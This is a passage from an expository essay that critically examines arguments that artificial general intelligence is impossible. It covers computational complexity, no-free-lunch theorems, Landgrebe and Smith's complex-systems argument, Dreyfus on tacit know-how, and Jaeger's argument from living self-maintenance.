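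Complexity results also describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger without limit, so they don't establish how hard a problem of a particular size is. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or humans can do. This is too sweeping, since cryptographers rely on some problems being hard in practice. But they choose those problems carefully, because a problem that is hard in the worst case may still be easy in most cases.

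There is also some evidence that human behaviour is easier to learn than the theorem suggests. Large language models learn from examples of human writing, and they continue it far better than chance. If 100 words out of a vocabulary of 50,000 would be acceptable at some point in a text, a random choice would be right one time in 500, whereas current models choose an acceptable word nearly every time. Van Rooij and colleagues would reply that these models still go wrong in a vast number of situations. That may be true, but their formal standard weights situations by how often they occur, so a program could fail in countless rare situations and still pass. Text is only one kind of human behaviour, so this doesn't prove that the rest is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

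### Whether the proof would also rule out humans

A useful test of any proof that AGI is impossible is whether it would also rule out human intelligence. Children learn much of how to behave from other people's behaviour within a few years. If no method could do this in a feasible time, children couldn't do it either.

The obvious reply is that children are born with brains already suited to the task. In machine learning, the assumptions a learner starts with are called its inductive bias. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a design well suited to pictures, and Guerzhoy argues that any proof about AGI would have to deal with the possibility of a bias equally well suited to human behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule out finding such a bias, though we may never find one.

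Van Rooij and colleagues can also say that having a mind is different from finding the program for one. Their proof allows human thinking to be fast even though the engineer's search is slow. Three of them had already applied complexity analysis to human researchers in *How hard is cognitive science?*, written with Rich, de Haan and colleagues, so they don't exempt people from such limits. But a researcher who cannot work out how minds function still has a mind, and a child who learns to talk has learned something from examples.

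Evolution is harder to judge because the theorem doesn't directly apply to natural selection, which didn't work by matching samples of human behaviour. The theorem thus leaves the origin of human minds unexplained. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks it is intractable for a physical process to produce human-level organisms must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. A defender of the theorem can avoid this choice by limiting the claim to learning from examples, but that leaves open other ways of building AGI.

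### The no-free-lunch theorems

A different argument is that no learner, human or machine, can be fully general. It usually relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists one version for learning from labelled examples and another for optimisation, the search for the best of many possible solutions. In the version for learning, every method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when results are averaged over all possible problems.

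A small example has two yes-or-no features and therefore four situations. A rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each situation, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible rules. Suppose a learner has seen the correct answers for three situations and has to guess the fourth. Two of the 16 rules fit what it has seen, and they disagree about the fourth. Whatever the learner guesses, it is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so averaged over all 16 rules it is right half the time. This holds whether the learner looks for sensible patterns or always bets against them.

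The theorem is correct, but the average gives every rule the same weight. With 20 features there are about a million situations, and the number of possible rules has more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of these rules are patternless, meaning that the shortest description of one is hardly shorter than a list of all million answers. No learner could do well on them, and nothing in them is worth learning. The problems that people care about come from a world where unsupported objects fall and most sentences follow a grammar. A learner that expects regularities will do better in that world than one that doesn't, and will do worse only on problems that it never meets.

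Guerzhoy makes a similar point, drawing on David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Learning from experience works in our universe, but logic doesn't guarantee that it will. Showing that a machine couldn't learn something in this universe therefore requires evidence about this universe.

### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

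The theorem came up in a public exchange in December 2025 between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun had said that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he considered brains extremely general, since in principle they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

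LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He agreed that a person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems. He supported this by counting possible visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, a visual task is a rule that gives a yes or no for every pattern of a million signals, and there are 2 to the power of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> such rules. A full description of the brain's connections would take perhaps 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, so brains can carry out at most 2 to the power of 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> of these rules, a vanishingly small share.

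The count shows that human brains are not universal. But like the no-free-lunch average, it gives every rule equal weight, and almost all of them would look like random noise. Hassabis was thinking of the very wide range of things that people can actually learn, so both men can be right. Neither position counts against AGI as most people use the term, because a machine with all our specialisations could do what we do, whether or not "general" was a good word for it.

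### AGI relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how performance is scored, and what resources the system may use. Majumdar considers claims about AGI that leave out these details undefined rather than false. One measure of generality in this framework is the system's average score across the tasks, weighted by how often each comes up.

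He applies the same standard to people. Humans are good at the tasks their environment and culture have prepared them for, and bad at others that are trivial for machines, such as arithmetic with very large numbers. "Human-level" is therefore a comparison with a particular and rather variable group, and he doesn't think it can serve as a theoretical definition. This is a fair criticism of loose talk about AGI, but many useful terms are relative in the same way and still describe real things. Whether someone is a good doctor, for example, depends on their patients and equipment.

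Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile, because an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer qualify as AGI. For example, if the pass mark is an average of 95%, a system that scores exactly 95% will fail as soon as slightly more of the tasks are ones it cannot do. A system comfortably above the pass mark is safer, because if scores run from 0 to 100%, replacing 1% of the tasks can lower the average by at most one percentage point.

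Majumdar also proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is an AGI. This follows from Rice's theorem, that no program can always tell whether any given program has a particular property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. A system couldn't reliably certify itself as an AGI either, which he sees as a problem for plans in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and checks its own generality at each step. But Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program has the property, or gathering good evidence by testing it. We also rely on tests and experience to judge general intelligence in humans, since nobody can certify it by inspecting a person's brain.

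### The infinite choice barrier

*AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, which ICBTheory presented on the forum Hacker News, also uses Rice's theorem, in an argument called the infinite choice barrier. Its central claim is that for any decision-making program and any margin of error, there is some problem on which the program misses the best answer by at least that margin. It argues that because no procedure can decide whether a program is close to optimal on every problem, no program is close to optimal on every problem.

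This doesn't follow, because a program can have a property even if that property is undecidable. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it always prints 0, but it is easy to write a program that always prints 0.

Even if every program does badly on some problem, so does every person. The author replies that humans can make a decision, though possibly a wrong one, where an algorithm would go on computing forever. But a programmer can also give a machine a time limit and have it choose the best option it has found by then, which may be wrong too. If humans can sometimes be wrong and still have general intelligence, the same should be true of machines. ICBTheory states the conclusion as a limit on "general intelligence—especially AGI", which on its face includes human intelligence.

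Another part of the argument is that a program works with a fixed set of symbols and so can never form a concept outside them. On this view, an AI that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at Einstein's idea that time is relative. But a fixed set of symbols can express new ideas, because symbols can be combined in unlimited ways. Einstein explained relativity in ordinary German and existing mathematical notation.

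## The argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a computation and deny that anyone could find the program. Jobst Landgrebe, who trained in medicine and biochemistry and founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, deny that anyone could even obtain the mathematical description that such a program would need. They made their case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022, second edition 2025) and defended it against critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). It has four premises:

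1. A computer can only carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. A computer could have general intelligence only by running an adequate model of such a system.
4. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system.

They conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence.

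In the book's definition, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon quotes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), a model is adequate if people can use it to build or imitate something that meets a given set of requirements. It can be inexact as long as its errors don't matter for those requirements. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that computers can model complex systems in part. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023) they compare these partial models to a weather forecast, and they now also describe large language models as partial models that get syntax mostly right.

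Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, and their argument does not depend on a soul or any other non-physical ingredient. They think the same limit on modelling applies to all organisms and to inanimate nature. This protects them from the charge of mysticism, but it also creates a difficulty, because engineers have had great success with parts of nature that, on this view, nobody can adequately model.

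### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. A computer chip with billions of transistors is complicated, but engineers can predict its behaviour from equations and rules. Landgrebe and Smith call such a chip a logic system. They count a turbulent stream of water as complex, even though it has far fewer kinds of parts.

Simon (2023), who reviewed the book for the philosophy journal *Dialectica*, lists the seven features by which it identifies complex systems:

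- The system gains and loses parts over time, including whole new kinds of part.
- How its parts interact depends on what they are, as with the different proteins in a cell.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in it at once.
- It is non-ergodic, so averages over its possible states don't predict its actual path.
- It draws energy from outside and therefore doesn't settle into equilibrium.
- The boundary between it and its surroundings keeps changing.
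- It is chaotic, which means that small differences at the start grow into large ones.

Chaos alone can make long-range prediction hopeless. Suppose an error in measuring a system doubles every day. An error of one part in a million will be as large as the measured quantity after about twenty days. Making the measurement a thousand times more precise gains only ten more days.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, points out a problem with the book's definition of complex systems. The book also describes them as systems that nobody can model well enough for technology to rely on the predictions. That definition makes premise 4 true almost automatically, but it leaves open whether human intelligence comes from a complex system. If the seven features define complexity instead, the brain is much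 more likely to qualify, although Simon notes that researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is. But then someone has to show that the features rule out an adequate model.

### Ergodicity and the gamble

Landgrebe and Smith rely most on non-ergodicity, a feature of complex systems. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history matches the average over all possible histories. For example, one die rolled a million times and a million dice rolled once each will both average about 3.5. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ, or if the average along a single history never settles down.

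Their example is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The expected factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the gamble appears to pay 5% a round. But over many rounds a player will win about half and lose about half. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or about 0.949 (√0.9) per round. The typical player therefore loses about 5% a round.

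The difference is visible after two rounds. If four players start with $100 and each get a different one of the four possible sequences of wins and losses, they end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,150, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players would be ahead, and a few players with enormous winnings account for the high average.

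The gamble is a good warning against using averages across many people to predict what will happen to one. It doesn't show that non-ergodic processes can't be modelled mathematically, since two numbers and a coin toss describe this one completely. It is even ergodic in a different quantity, the logarithm of the factor per round, which has the same average along one long history as across players. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regularities. They may be right, but then the obstacle to modelling is the lack of regularities, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish.

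### From the gamble to machine learning

In supervised learning, a training procedure adjusts a program until its average error on a set of examples is small. Engineers estimate how often the program will be wrong in use from that average or, preferably, from its average error on held-back examples. The usual guarantees for this estimate assume that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples.

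Suppose a lender trains a program on loans made while house prices were rising, and the program misjudges 2% of a new sample of loans from the same years. If house prices then collapse, the theory no longer constrains the error rate, which might stay at 2% or rise to 40%.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, and that nobody can therefore collect an adequate sample of them. A commenter on *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a forum post that criticises their book, sums up the claim as "human intelligence does not have a representative data set".

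But a non-ergodic process can have a distribution that never changes. In the gamble, the chance of winning is one half in every round, so a program that had watched a thousand rounds could estimate the odds for all later ones. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need the separate claim that the patterns behind human behaviour keep changing. That claim is plausible for slang and stock markets, but much less so for arithmetic or the way objects fall.

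Even when the distribution changes, a program without a guarantee may still succeed. Suppose a program is trained on sums of numbers below 1,000 and then tested on twelve-digit numbers. If it has memorised answers, it will fail, but if it has learned to add column by column and carry, it will be right every time. We can't infer from the lack of a guarantee which of these it has done.

Landgrebe and Smith predict failure anyway, because they think machines cannot cope with word sequences that are not in their training material. Taken literally, this is false. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible sequences of twenty words, so people constantly give language models passages that have never appeared before, and the models usually respond sensibly. The prediction is more plausible if it concerns entirely new kinds of situation. Landgrebe and Smith don't accept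 high benchmark scores as evidence against it, because they think leaked test questions and other flaws inflate the scores.

### The universal approximation theorems

Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. They concern networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Each unit multiplies the inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve σ. The network's output is a weighted sum of the results:

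g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

Here A and C contain the weights and b the constants. If σ is S-shaped, subtracting one unit's output from the output of another that rises slightly earlier produces a bump. Adding enough bumps of the right heights in the right places can approximate any continuous curve over a limited range, as closely as desired. The theorems extend this to many inputs and to any continuous σ that isn't a polynomial. So if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it over a limited range.

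Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They add that the theorems cover a limited range of inputs, whereas the real world is open-ended. Both points are correct. They also object that the theorems presuppose a stable function, which a non-ergodic system may not have. This is less convincing, because even if what a person says depends on the whole conversation, it can still be a function that takes the whole conversation as its input. If chance plays a part, the function can instead give the probabilities of different replies. In any case, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the obstacle is not what networks can represent.

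### Simulating a brain

Another reply to Landgrebe and Smith appeals to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, by which a universal computer could simulate the brain like any other finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith have three answers:

1. The principle is unproven, and they think modern physics doesn't support it, because physicists have good models mostly of artificial or highly idealised situations.
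2. A simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, this would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and the Hamiltonian, the expression for their energy that determines how the state changes. It would also mean describing the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could make the measurements.
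3. Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system. It would not be able to predict an open environment.

In these answers they concede that simulation in principle is compatible with their position, and they don't claim that a complex system is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. But they deny that anyone could ever obtain the model it would require. In the terms used here, that makes AGI impossible in practice, although they still call it mathematically impossible.

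The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> particles applies to copying one brain at one moment. Simon compares this with predicting a hurricane. Forecasters cannot say to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. A person who hoped to live on as a computer program might need an exact copy, but AGI only requires another system with human-level intelligence.

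Landgrebe and Smith argue that the whole system has to work, because drugs and neurological or psychiatric diseases impair the brain even when they disturb only part of it. This shows that some details matter. But people also stay intelligent through sleep, fever, coffee and the constant replacement of molecules in their brains, so a great many details don't matter. Neuroscientists would have to find out which details a model needs.

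It is also odd to object that a simulated brain could not predict an open environment, because a real brain can't either. If the simulation received the same signals as a person and responded as that person would, it would do everything AGI requires.

### Whether the impossibility is mathematical

In the book, Landgrebe and Smith say that no solution exists "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and they give the example of deciding whether any given program will halt, which no program can do in every case. Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They examine the known kinds of mathematical model and argue that each one fails for complex systems. Rapaport thinks this shows at most that mathematicians have no suitable method now, not that there could never be one.

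Landgrebe and Smith appeal to the size of the breakthrough that would be needed and to the opinion of leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that the breakthrough would have to be a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. The physicists' opinion is a reason not to expect such a revolution soon, but it can't show that one is impossible.

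Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Well-established laws of physics forbid perpetual motion, but Landgrebe and Smith have identified no law that forbids AGI.

The book contains one short deductive argument, which Simon examines. A computer is a logic system, so anything that runs on it is a process of a logic system. Landgrebe and Smith infer that a program can adequately model only logic systems. Simon objects that this confuses what a model is with what it represents. A flat map, for example, can accurately represent mountains.

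### Whether an approximate model would be enough

Rapaport's other main objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model of the brain. Intelligence varies from person to person, and a machine only has to fall within the human range. He argues similarly about self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith ask for the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but human drivers have accidents too, so a car that had fewer serious ones would be good enough. Rapaport compares them to someone who argues that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

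He adds that intelligence may require leaving things out, because anyone who tried to account for every detail of the world would never manage to act. In an example he takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek, a balloonist has no use for the position of each atom of gas in the balloon.

Landgrebe and Smith have answered that they never asked for perfection. They claim that nobody has any idea how to model a complex system like the brain at any level of exactness, even the brain of a parrot that solves a new problem without trial and error. This is a fair correction, since their definition of an adequate model allows for approximation. But it means they also have to show that every model people could obtain would be too rough for general intelligence, and pointing out that the brain is chaotic or non-ergodic doesn't show this.

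Whether a rough model is good enough depends on its purpose. There is no general formula for the exact paths of three bodies moving under mutual gravity, and such systems can be chaotic. Even so, as Simon points out, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres wide and about 7 million miles away, and changed the asteroid's course. But NASA could not predict the weather a month ahead or consistently beat the stock market. Nobody has shown whether intelligence is more like the asteroid or the weather in this respect. Simon leaves open whether fully complex systems can be modelled adequately, but he doubts that Landgrebe and Smith have ruled it out for good.

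### Building what nobody can model

Even if the brain could not be modelled, engineers might build an intelligent machine without first modelling intelligence. Rapaport notes that people build steam engines although, by Landgrebe and Smith's standard, nobody can fully analyse them. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* adds the internet, the global economy and neural networks themselves, whose inner workings researchers are still trying to decipher. Landgrebe and Smith partly agree. They say no mathematical model exists of how friction on a tyre slows a car, and engineers can rely on tests instead.

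The commenter on the forum post thinks this reply misses the point, because Landgrebe and Smith's limit on imitating complex systems is supposed to hold whether or not anyone understands those systems. A neural network is still a mathematical function and has to learn from data that represent human intelligence. The defence is reasonable, but it brings the dispute back to whether a program can succeed when the future differs from its training data.

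Schulz and Hastings (2024), in *What is a machine?*, agree that nobody could engineer an emulation of the whole brain, but they object that evolution produced brains without design. If people built machines that could copy themselves with variations, natural selection might eventually make some of their descendants intelligent. Schulz and Hastings consider this unlikely and expect it would take a very long time, but their objection only requires that it be possible. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a machine cannot evolve, because its designers fix the set of states it can be in. But a fixed set can still leave a great deal of room for variation and selection. A gigabyte of computer memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states.

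An anonymous reviewer suggests in *Your Book Review* (2023) that if people can build complex systems they don't understand, the argument may show only that nobody will be able to give formal guarantees about how intelligent machines will behave.

### How brains cope with the same world

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are materialists, so they must hold that some physical process in the organism makes it possible. On their view, no adequate models of storms, markets or other people exist, so that process must work without such models. A machine might therefore be able to do the same.

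Simon doubts that people cope as well as this account suggests. They don't do as well as someone with an accurate model of every storm and stock market crash would. If coping only means getting by with rough and often mistaken expectations, a computer may be able to do that too, and the best tools people have for hurricanes are computer models.

Landgrebe and Smith believe that people can cope with complex systems because they are complex systems themselves, and that a computer will never be one. Simon thinks that computers can run systems with many of the seven features. His example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce patterns that move, collide and build other patterns, and often the only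 way to find out what will happen is to run the program. Simon also mentions neural networks, whose internal settings keep changing during training, when small differences can lead to different results.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that a program does not become a complex system just because its output resembles that of one. But AGI is defined by the tasks a machine can do, so the right output would be enough. They would still have to show that there are human tasks only a complex system can do. One candidate is practical intelligence, a largely unconscious skill that they discuss in the second edition. They think nobody could ever collect training data for it.

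## Bodies, living organisms and know-how that resists rules

People doubted that a machine could have practical skill before machine learning existed. Turing discussed an early version of this doubt in 1950 as the "argument from informality of behaviour". No set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation. For example, a driver's rule to stop at red lights and go at green ones doesn't help if a fault makes both light up together. A machine does run on a complete set of rules, so, the argument goes, people are not machines.

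Turing replied that "rules" can mean two things. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can know and act on, such as "stop at red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People have no complete rules of conduct, but their behaviour may still follow complete laws, and whether people are machines depends on those laws. It would also be hard to show that no such laws exist. Turing had written a small program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict new answers from earlier ones. Failing to find a pattern in the answers would not show that the program followed no rules.

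The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument wrongly moves from claims about what people ought to do to claims about what they will do. If the world is deterministic, laws govern what both people and machines will do. If it isn't, no such laws exist for either, because engineers can let a machine take input from random physical events.

### Dreyfus on knowing what matters

Dreyfus gave the objection more substance in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and a revised edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He is often remembered for his doubts about computer chess, but his main target was the attempt to write down facts about the everyday world and rules for using them. His argument comes down to four premises:

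1. To act intelligently in everyday life, one has to notice which few of countless facts are relevant.
2. People get this sense of relevance from having a body with needs and skills, and from growing up in a culture.
3. Nobody can write it down as explicit rules.
4. A digital computer can use only explicit facts and rules.

It follows that no digital computer can act intelligently in everyday life.

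Premise 3 rests on a regress. In Dreyfus's example, someone betting on a horse normally looks at its age, past races and jockey, but it might also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A programmer can add a rule for each of these, but the new rules have exceptions too, and the program then needs further rules for which rules apply. People avoid this regress because some things simply strike them as important.

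Dreyfus was largely right about programs built in this way. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to compile a database of common-sense facts. After forty years it had reached 25 million entries. The computer scientist Peter Denning concludes that even this many entries did not give expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, enough common sense to be experts. In *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, his publisher's announcement of a new book, he takes Cyc as confirmation that people cannot state much of what makes them experts.

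Premise 4 is less secure because it mixes two levels of description. A neural network follows explicit rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. Nobody has to write a rule about jockeys or sarcasm, because training adjusts the numbers until the network responds well to examples. In Turing's terms, the network has complete laws of behaviour without complete rules of conduct, as he thought people might.

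In the 1992 edition, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks can learn without explicit rules, but argued that a network would generalise from its examples as people do only if it shared their needs, bodies and upbringing. Large language models count against a strong version of this claim. They have no bodies, yet someone who mentions the jockey's quarrel to a current model doesn't usually have to explain why it might affect the race. Models seem able to learn much of a culture's sense of what matters from its writing. Text is a poorer guide to things people rarely describe, such as how hard to grip an egg, so Dreyfus's claim remains more plausible for bodily skill. But experiments will have to determine whether a machine can learn such skills from other kinds of data.

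### Tacit knowledge

Philosophers use Michael Polanyi's term "tacit" for knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. In *Turing's Mistake*, Denning (2026) argues that human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge and that machines can never have it. According to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he finds it in five areas: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and social and historical culture.

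Denning argues that a computer can process only what has a physical encoding, and that tacit knowledge is hard to encode. A virtuoso violinist, for instance, can play beautifully but cannot tell a beginner how to do it. He says we can often store a description of a skilled result in a machine, but "we do not know how to encode the embodied knowledge for skillful performance".

But the violinist's pupils don't learn from a description either. They listen, watch, try for themselves and respond to correction. Roboticists use a similar method, in which a person steers a robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. A network then learns which movements suit which images. The recordings capture the skill without anyone having to put it into words. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π0.5, which had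 learned partly from such recordings, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The robots made mistakes, the company ran its own tests, and tidying a kitchen falls far short of playing the violin. Still, it is a practical skill, and the robots used it in unfamiliar surroundings.

Denning himself says that neural networks will form a kind of tacit knowledge that humans cannot understand. If so, the need for encoding doesn't prevent machines from having knowledge that nobody can state. He must then rely on the claim that machines' tacit knowledge will always differ from ours, and he describes humans and machines as "aliens across an uncrossable divide". But two systems can differ greatly inside and still do the same tasks. Denning adds that a robot without a biological body could not grasp how a musician feels while playing. That may be true, but it concerns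 what the robot experiences rather than what it can do.

He also argues that every remark depends on a context, which depends on earlier conversations with their own contexts, and so on without end. This is close to Dreyfus's regress. But people don't trace the contexts to the end either, so understanding a remark well enough to answer it can't require doing so.

### The argument from life

Dreyfus and Denning both say that the body matters, but a critic can ask what a living body has that a robot's lacks. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, answer that an organism makes and maintains itself, which biologists call autopoiesis.

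Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses a single cell as an example. The cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble into working parts, including the cell's membrane, but only under the right chemical conditions. The membrane maintains those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves the cell, and the metabolism depends on them too. Each process therefore helps to produce the others, and the cell dies if they stop, so some things are good or bad for the cell itself. For example, a bacterium that swims towards food is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

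Goals, in turn, make objects useful. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a particular creature. A step affords climbing to a person but not to a fish. Roli and colleagues illustrate the idea with an engine block. Engineers design it to power a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack coconuts. They argue that nobody could list all such uses beforehand, and that one use doesn't imply another, so knowing that the block can hold down paper doesn't tell you that it can open coconuts.

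Their argument against AGI has four premises:

1. General intelligence requires choosing one's own goals and finding new uses for things.
2. Only a system that maintains itself has goals of its own.
3. Nobody can list the possible uses of things in advance.
4. An algorithm can work only with objects and properties that its designers defined in advance, explicitly or implicitly, and with whatever follows from them.

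Roli and colleagues conclude that no algorithm could have general intelligence, even if it controlled a robot. If they are right, AGI is impossible in principle on any digital computer, though not in every artificial system. They leave open that engineers might build intelligent robots out of living cells, and Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory.

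### Whether intelligence needs goals of its own

The first premise comes from their definition of general intelligence, a list of seven abilities that includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". But AGI only has to do the tasks, so they need a reason to think a system without goals of its own would fail at them.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that a fact is relevant only in relation to a goal, so nothing can be relevant to a system that wants nothing. This would explain the sense of relevance that Dreyfus thought computers lacked. But a goal set by someone else also makes some facts relevant and others not. A translator putting a contract into French may not care about the contract, but still knows that the wording matters more than the typeface.

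Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence requires goals of one's own. They argue that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it never spoke without being asked. Will Conner, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, finds this argument hasty. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. That seems right for intermediate goals. Someone who wants to repair a roof may first have to decide to borrow a ladder. But a planning program can also set itself intermediate goals, such as writing a test before it changes software. On Jaeger's view, it lacks an ultimate goal that comes from its own organisation.

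People didn't choose their ultimate goals either, since natural selection gave them hunger and fear. Jaeger can answer that an organism's drive to stay alive still arises from the way it works, whereas a designer imposes a program's goals from outside. But this difference in where the goals come from doesn't show a difference in what organisms and programs can do. Bacteria maintain themselves without being generally intelligent, so self-maintenance is not enough for general intelligence. It may not be necessary either. Every generally intelligent creature we know of is alive, but they all contain water too, and a trait they share isn't necessarily one that general intelligence requires.

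A better case might come from tasks in which nobody supplies the goal. Brain Inspired's podcast interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) presents judging which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. If machines without needs were consistently poor at choosing research questions, for example, that would support Jaeger's view. That weakness could be measured, and it does not follow from the definition of an algorithm.

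Roli and colleagues also claim that a program's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from "the historicity of internal organization". In a forum discussion of the paper, titled *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a participant replies that this phrase just means memory, and that language models have plenty of it in their learned weights and in the text of the current conversation. This is a good objection to the claim as worded, since models with different training can produce different outputs from the same input. It doesn't show that the models maintain themselves, which is a stronger condition than having a past.

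### Whether a machine could maintain itself

Jaeger grants that programs can imitate self-producing processes, and that some already do, but he denies that this would make a program alive. A cell's genes carry the instructions for the enzymes that read those genes, so what one might call the cell's software builds the hardware that runs it. Computer engineers deliberately keep the two apart so that one machine can run many programs. A program can be stored, erased and reloaded without harm, and it does no work to stay in existence. Putting it in a robot doesn't change this, because engineers still have to supply the motors and sensors.

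Jaeger thinks a program could overcome the difference only by generating its own hardware according to its own goals. That would require a new kind of computer architecture and much more adaptable materials, which he doubts anyone will develop soon, if ever. But he identifies no physical law against it. An automated factory that made and repaired all its own machinery, including its computers, would be extremely hard to build but doesn't seem impossible.

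A group that includes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has a more modest proposal. According to USC Chan, a division of the University of Southern California, the group wants to give AI systems something like the body's regulation of its internal state, mainly to make them safer. A robot might, for example, monitor its temperature and battery and give up a task that threatened either. Jaeger and colleagues would say that such motivation is imposed from outside and only mimics an organism's, because true motivation comes from being fragile and mortal. But the imitation would be enough for AGI if it led the machine to do the same tasks.

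### Whether the uses have to be listed in advance

A program may be able to find new uses for an engine block without a list of every possible use, which nobody could write. Roli and colleagues accept that an algorithm could work out how to open the coconut if it had three pieces of information: the block has hard, sharp corners, coconuts are breakable, and hitting a breakable thing against a hard, sharp corner can break it. None of these facts is specifically about opening coconuts with engine blocks, and the same facts would also let the program break a coconut on a kerb, or a flowerpot on the engine block.

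They answer that the program has discovered nothing new in this case, because the use was already implicit in what it knew. But a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block also relies on knowing that hard edges break shells, so by that standard the person has discovered nothing new either.

In their Lego comparison, a program can combine the bricks in a vast number of ways, but someone with sticky tape and a cutter can join them in ways the makers never planned and cut them into any shape. This is fair for a program that represents only whole bricks and how they click together. A program that represents the plastic as millions of tiny pieces can simulate a cut almost anywhere. A fixed format can still represent new things, as can the fixed set of symbols in the infinite choice barrier. A camera can photograph objects invented after it was made, and human eyes can see new objects with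 a fixed set of receptors.

Finding the useful possibility among so many is a harder problem. Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only the engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp, or that it can push the block to the left. They ask how it could tell which discovery was progress. If it has to combine several such discoveries and gets no sign of success before the last one, it can succeed only by luck.

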